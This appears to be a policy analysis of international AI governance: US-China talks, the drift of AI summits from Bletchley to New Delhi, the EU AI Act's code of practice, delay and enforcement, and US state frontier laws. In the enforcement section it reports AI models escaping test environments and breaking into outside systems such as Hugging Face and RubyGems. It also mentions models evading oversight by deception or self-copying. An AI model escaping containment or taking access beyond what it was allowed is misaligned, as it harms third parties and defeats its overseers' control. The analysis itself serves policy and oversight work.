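At that second meeting, in Washington in September, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately set a limit, writing, "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan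 (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

In Shenzhen, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American labs had to keep their lead. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

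These talks are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which any restraint means losing. The two governments were willing to discuss limits while they competed over chips, at least where neither would give up much by agreeing. The talks are much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on training powerful models, because neither side is known to have offered any. Xi also risked little by making his statements while Trump was refusing regulation anyway.

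For strategists, the incident channel may be the most useful result so far. Before either government can rely on it, someone has to define an AI incident and decide what evidence to share and how to share it without revealing military or commercial secrets. People with technical training could start on this without first persuading anyone in Washington that the US and China are not really in a race.

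## How the AI summits moved away from safety

In November 2023, Britain hosted at Bletchley Park the first of a series of international AI summits, where the United States and China both signed a warning about catastrophic AI risk. Three more summits have followed, and the declaration from the latest, in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the word "safety".

Agenda dilution occurs when a forum keeps meeting but weakens its original purpose by adding, renaming or dropping topics. It differs from broadening, in which a forum takes on new subjects or members but continues its original work. A fisheries commission that starts to discuss tourism has broadened its agenda if it still sets catch limits, but diluted it if the limits lapse. If the members stop coming, they have abandoned the forum.

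Counting mentions of safety is a poor test of whether the summits moved away from it, because a longer list of subjects leaves less room for each. A better test is whether governments finished the safety work they had set themselves at the previous summit.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed the first summit text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Most AI risk strategists could have agreed with that assessment. But the governments promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, base national policies on it, and support a research network. The summit series was never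 only about catastrophe, since the declaration also covers bias, privacy and help for developing countries.

The second summit, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "safety". The texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. However, they are more specific about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley text. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that models could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised the risk of models evading human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

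The ministers then planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Seoul thus broadened the summit agenda but kept safety on it. Its main loss was China, which signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

### The turn at Paris

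The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), listed priorities such as wider access to AI, jobs, competitive markets and sustainability, and announced a platform for public-interest AI. Its signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the effect of AI on the integrity of information. The statement contained no thresholds and no longer mentioned weapons or loss of control, so the broader agenda had now weakened the focus on safety.

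The summits began to move away from safety before the new American administration took office. The Seoul declaration already uses the name "AI Action Summit" for the French meeting, so France had chosen it by May 2024, almost six months before Donald Trump's election. President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic summit about innovation, investment, sustainability and inclusion, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The organisers also hoped to attract money to Europe's AI industry, according to an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that France announced more than €109 billion in investment pledges.

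Vice President JD Vance began his speech on 11 February by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and spoke about opportunity instead. He said AI was as important as the invention of the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). He also told other governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. Vance left after speaking and missed Macron's closing address. Macron agreed about cutting red tape but defended some regulation as necessary for trust.

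The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a new start for international AI policy. The speech changed little on catastrophic risk, because the French had already written a text that barely mentioned it. It mattered more because it showed other governments that Washington would not help them agree on limits for frontier developers, most of which are American.

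The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS. Britain objected that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", as the minister Twycross (2025) explained in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords.

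Britain's explanation for not signing may have been a defence of the Bletchley agenda, but Britain never published the wording it wanted. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain may simply have preferred not to sign without the Americans, though its official explanation doesn't support this.

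### New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91 endorsers.

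The governments could agree because the declaration requires little of them. Its seven themes include skills, energy efficiency and access to computing, and it describes most of the resulting charters and platforms as voluntary. The passage closest to safety is about "secure and trusted AI". In it, the governments said it was important to better understand "potential security aspects" and recognised the importance of industry-led measures. They also acknowledged a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which could be useful to safety researchers. The text doesn't mention severe risks or the unfinished thresholds.

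| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic risk in the text | Company commitments | Who stayed out, and why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or failures of control | Four developers agreed to testing before release | No leading AI power |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Severe risks from weapons assistance and evasion of oversight | Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks | China; the texts give no reason |
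| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None new in the statement | United States (multilateralism, diversity language); Britain (too little on governance and security) |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None | None in the declaration | No leading AI power |
| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known; "safe use" is part of one priority | Not yet known | Not yet known |

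Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, lists prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the two priorities. The summit's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run the physics centre CERN. The main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

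The word "safe" has returned, but it now describes how people use AI, while much of the Bletchley declaration concerned what models might be capable of. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In *Parldigi direkt*, the Swiss member of parliament Andrey (2026) urged that the summit produce more than "a nice group photo". The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

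### What companies did with their Seoul promises

The most concrete result of any of the summits was a set of commitments that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, accepted in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk low enough.

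Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the same twelve, so the number had not grown in the meantime. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI, 01.AI, MiniMax and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

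A published framework can still omit part of what the company promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all three. So by a fairly strict reading, six of twenty companies had put the core of the promise in writing. This reading may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds not based on capabilities.

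In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had since weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strict rules and several of its reviewers share its worries, so the grades it gave companies deserve some caution. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check than the grades. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises open models even though their users can add the safeguards they need.

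The retreat may not break the Seoul promise. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly, so a company can drop any part of the promise it comes to regret.

Even so, the Seoul promises had more effect than the table of summits suggests. Before Seoul, only a few companies had written down when they would stop. Legislators could later borrow the idea, and METR quotes the section of California's SB 53 that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The voluntary promises helped with what Kingdon calls "softening up", which means getting people used to a proposal before it is adopted. Strategists who worked on the Seoul text were probably right to do so, though it would have been a mistake to count it as a lasting restraint.

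### The institutes and the scientific report

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, where four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute had no statutory power to compel them.

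Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to start work on criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

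The summits and the institute were both renamed, but their work changed in different ways. Governments added subjects to the summits until catastrophic risk was no longer on the agenda, whereas Britain narrowed the institute's remit and kept most of its work on catastrophic risk. The narrowing removed much of the institute's work on discrimination but had little effect on its work on engineered pandemics. Britain also continued to fund technical alignment research, including through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025.

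The international network of institutes grew out of the Seoul summit, where ten countries and the EU stated their "shared ambition" to build one for sharing evaluations, data and information about models. Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they too dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes fairly well what testing bodies can do together, and the network never had the power to tell companies or governments what to do with the results.

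The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, also continued, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, just before Paris, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies where appropriate. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration repeats that intention or mentions the report.

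### Lost purpose or wider participation

Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and the record mostly supports that. Governments met in Paris and New Delhi without finishing the thresholds, and stopped naming the risks that had brought them together, even as the models became much more capable.

The shift can also be read as a way to include countries left out at Bletchley. Most developing countries had no part in the first declaration, although decisions about AI would affect them. In a Paris speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" to development and practical uses. A government with no frontier company and little computing power can reasonably care more about access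 to AI than about thresholds for training runs abroad. Excluded countries might also have resisted rules that only a few rich countries wrote.

Wider participation helps explain why the summits took up new subjects, but it explains less well why they moved away from safety. The Bletchley declaration covered catastrophic risk, development aid and the digital divide in about two pages. Larger gatherings can also discuss catastrophe. In July 2026 several thousand people from more than 170 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported. Axios quoted Guterres as telling a UN conference there the same day, "We may be the last generation able to set the terms" on which people and machines live together. His speech was not a commitment, but he gave it in a much larger forum than Bletchley.

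Some strategists concluded that they should shift their effort from global agreements to the interests of middle powers. These are countries, such as Canada, France, Japan and India, that have considerable wealth or diplomatic weight but do not control the leading AI companies. An agreement on training frontier models needs American consent, and the United States would not sign even the mild Paris statement. Middle powers have their own reasons to want protection from AI-enabled attacks, dependable access to the best models and some independent knowledge of what those models can do. A strategist can help one government build a testing institute without waiting for eighty others to agree. Britain, which had all of these motives, built one without a treaty.

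A middle power can't stop a training run in another country. It may also regulate developers lightly to attract data centres, and at Paris the host government was plainly thinking about investment. So for strategists who want to be able to halt AI development, cooperation with most middle powers is only a partial substitute for an American or Chinese commitment. The Netherlands and Japan are more useful than most because their companies make equipment that advanced chip factories depend on, and their help would make Barnett's scheme for tracking chips much easier to run.

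The two approaches can also be combined at Geneva. The Swiss have opened the preparatory consultations to researchers and civil society. A modest request would be for governments to finish the work ministers began in Seoul, by agreeing on which capabilities would pose severe risks and having the institutes measure them.

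## The EU code of practice under pressure to simplify and delay

President Trump ended the reporting duty for large American training runs with one line of an executive order. The European Union put its duties for AI developers in a statute, the AI Act, which can be changed only if the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposes an amendment and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. In 2025 companies, the US government and several European leaders pressed for changes, so the AI Act is a good test of whether a statute withstands political pressure better than an executive order.

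Politicians called most of the proposed changes "simplification", but the word can refer to simplifying, delaying or weakening a rule. Simplifying a rule makes it cheaper to comply with without changing the required result, as when a regulator merges two forms. Delaying a rule postpones the date when people must comply or when a regulator can punish them. Weakening a rule reduces what it requires or exempts some people from it.

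A delay can also weaken a rule permanently. The AI Act has strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or policing. Most systems already on sale when those rules start to apply are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool during a postponement may therefore never have to make that tool comply.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

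The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which developers can build into many products. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such rules. Legislators added them during the negotiations and kept them even though France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation in November 2023.

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of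 models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

The Act states these extra duties in a few lines and doesn't specify how much testing is enough, but the code of practice sets this out in detail. Signing the code is voluntary, though the duties are binding either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show compliance by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods.

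Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, wants to sell it in Europe and refuses to sign the code. It still has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold and meet every duty above. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to demonstrate compliance "through other means". In practice it would probably compare its own measures with the code, explain each difference, and expect more questions than a signatory gets. If the explanation fails, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The €15 million floor is much harsher on small firms, since a start-up with sales of €100 million could owe 15 percent of its turnover.

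### How outside experts wrote the code

The Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and governance inside companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. According to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 people took part.

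The chairs published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, but the Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and commits it to certain actions at each level. It then identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model for each risk, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it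 isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

Before releasing a model, the company sends a report with its evidence and reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find anyone qualified. After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

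This is much of what sixteen companies had promised in Seoul, but a regulator now reads the results. California later put some similar duties into state law. Georgetown's CSET thought the chapter might shape expectations for frontier developers worldwide. But under the chapter, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and the public gets at most a summary of the framework and reports that the AI Office receives in full.

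The text became shorter between drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The third draft also replaced the performance indicators for each measure in earlier versions with sharper reporting duties. Most of this was simplification, because the chairs merged overlapping commitments. But one change did weaken the code. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. Under the final version, companies decide whether it is a systemic risk for their model, though the catastrophic risks remain on the list. Britain made a similar change when it renamed its safety institute, keeping catastrophic risks and dropping discrimination.

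The Commission lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that stays out has less certainty about what the Commission will accept, so the complaint about uncertainty makes more sense if Meta feared that signing would bind it to more than the law does. No large Chinese developer signed either.

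Elon Musk's xAI disliked much of the Act but signed the code's safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, so it must show in some other way that it meets those duties. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Most frontier developers already had safety frameworks of some kind, whereas the copyright rules threatened their supply of training data.

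### The campaign for a pause

In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. Two months earlier in Paris, Vice President Vance had attacked excessive regulation.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, made a broader request in an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules and asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. A week later, Mistral said it would sign the code, even though it had supported a pause.

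National leaders mostly focused on high-risk systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, argued in June 2025 that the rules should wait because the technical standards weren't ready. On 18 November, France and Germany jointly called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk duties.

The Commission changed its position during the autumn. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 23 September, in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen opposed a delay, even though the Commission was considering one. Seven weeks later, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* that she was planning "targeted amendments". The Commission published them on 19 November as part of the digital omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws.

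### What the omnibus changed

The AI part of the omnibus took eight months to become law. Parliament adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) described the changes as the first formal amendments to the Act.

| Provision | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
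| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
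| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The duties for general-purpose models therefore remained intact. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide that lists eleven changes, found that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) noted that they also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The law added new bans on abusive images, which the Slovenian regulator sets out in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, although its sponsors had presented it as a way to reduce burdens.

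By the definitions above, the omnibus mostly delayed the Act. It also simplified some requirements, such as paperwork for medium-sized companies, and weakened the Act somewhat, because high-risk systems launched during the extra 12 or 16 months can stay exempt.

This is fairly good evidence that a statute can withstand pressure that an executive order can't. Most of the American requirements on companies disappeared in 2025, while the EU's requirements for frontier developers survived a year of lobbying. But von der Leyen led the Commission both when the Act passed and when the omnibus did, so the Act has not yet faced a change of power like the one that ended Order 14110. The EU requirements also survived partly because they already applied and most large developers had signed the code, which left those developers with less reason to fight for repeal than they would have had a year earlier.

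The statute took much longer, however. The Commission gained the power to fine a frontier developer more than five years after its first draft. A strategist who expects dangerous models within two or three years can't rely on a new law of this kind, and would do better to work on how officials apply the existing one.

### Was the delay justified?

Companies had a good argument for delay because the official European standards were late. A company that follows such a standard can presume that its high-risk system complies with the Act. Without the standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and perhaps redesign its product when the standard arrived. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as one reason for the postponement.

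The same argument does little to support a pause for general-purpose models. Their developers had the code, which came late, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Cost is also a weak objection, at least to the systemic-risk duties, because a company that can pay for 10^25 FLOP of training can usually afford to test the model. The complaint about unclear duties has more force, though a pause alone wouldn't have made them clearer. Companies that follow the code have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance that a model will escape human control.

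Opponents of the delay worried that it might encourage more firms to wait next time, since firms that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little from doing so, while those that waited saved the money. Companies also supply many of the experts who write standards, so industry can contribute to the shortage it complains about, though nobody has shown that companies slowed the work on purpose.

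The Commission's proposal would have made this problem worse. The high-risk rules would have started once standards and other guidance were ready or, at the latest, on the dates now in the law, so slow progress on standards would have postponed the rules. Parliament and the governments replaced this with fixed dates, which largely removed the reward for delay.

Companies asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got 12 to 16 months where standards were missing and no delay where a code existed. This outcome fits the argument about standards better than the claim that lobbying alone decided it. Lobbying probably still mattered. The standards were already late in September 2025, when Virkkunen opposed a delay, so their lateness alone doesn't explain why she had changed her position by November.

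### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Executive Order 14110 never gave the US government comparable powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), a procedural rule from July, lets officials request source code, model weights and the same access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company turn off logging of what they do, which is useful because a company that could see the tests might train its next model to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market over an apparent breach before it opens formal proceedings.

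Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

By then the Office had to deal with a harder case, OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

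In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires. OpenAI had signed the code, and the reporting duty had applied for nine months, but the Commission could not yet impose a fine.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were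 becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was still assessing the answers.

These cases may depend on an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both companies were running tests. But the Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is product law, built around the moment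 a company puts something on the market.

The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that can break out during testing is dangerous before anyone sells it. That reading is easier to defend for a model that later went on sale in Europe than for one that never left the laboratory. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission. But legislators wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind, and a court could well decide that it doesn't apply to a breakout. If the companies win, the Act will have a gap at the stage that worries many strategists most, and closing it would take another amendment.

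Even a successful case may be slow. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened investigations of Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them thirteen months later. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in about January 2028, and the models involved would be long out of date by then. Interim measures could work faster, but the Commission hasn't used them.

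The AI Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each provider that received questions in August. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for all the Office's safety staff. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises them and held a special meeting in October to discuss the incidents.

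An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about test results and computing power. The RubyGems case supports the letter's argument, since the reporting system relied on OpenAI to report its own incident.

Technical alignment researchers can help here without changing careers. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. Many of the best-qualified evaluators work for those companies or take their money. A funder who paid a few good teams to stay free of such contracts would give the AI Office qualified evaluators to appoint when it first demands access to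 a model's weights.

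## State AI laws and federal attempts to override them

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the only American statutes that require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk have come from state legislatures. The states also moved faster than the EU. California had a frontier safety law in force by January 2026, less than two years after a state senator introduced the first bill. But Congress can override state laws, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to get state AI laws overridden or blocked.

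### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme where it conflicts with state law. Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. It is implied when the statute doesn't specify this but a court concludes that Congress meant to displace state law, either because federal rules cover the whole field or because the state law conflicts with them. A state law conflicts with federal law if nobody could obey both, or if it obstructs Congress's goals.

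A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour and states may require more. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal rule. A moratorium with no federal rule behind it is a ceiling that bars states from setting any requirements at all.

A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, because such an order is an instruction to federal officials. An agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given it power over the subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), as writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC campaigns against preemption, but this part of its argument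 is ordinary constitutional law, and the White House has in practice accepted it by asking Congress for a statute.

### SB 1047 and what California kept of it

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure.

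Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and he limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

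Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The objection was fair, but a bill that addressed it would have covered more developers, which the companies lobbying for a veto would probably have opposed too.

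Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report in June 2025 favoured transparency and outside verification. Wiener based SB 53 largely on the report, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
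| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
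| Highest penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the duties to disclose but dropped the duty not to release a dangerous model. A company must publish the thresholds it uses and follow its own plan, but it decides what the plan contains. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) cites xAI as a company that complies cursorily, with a "barebones" document, and notes that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

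### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after it passed. The version the legislature approved in June 2025 also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators replace most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The replacement dropped the release ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave the state's financial regulator some power to write further rules.

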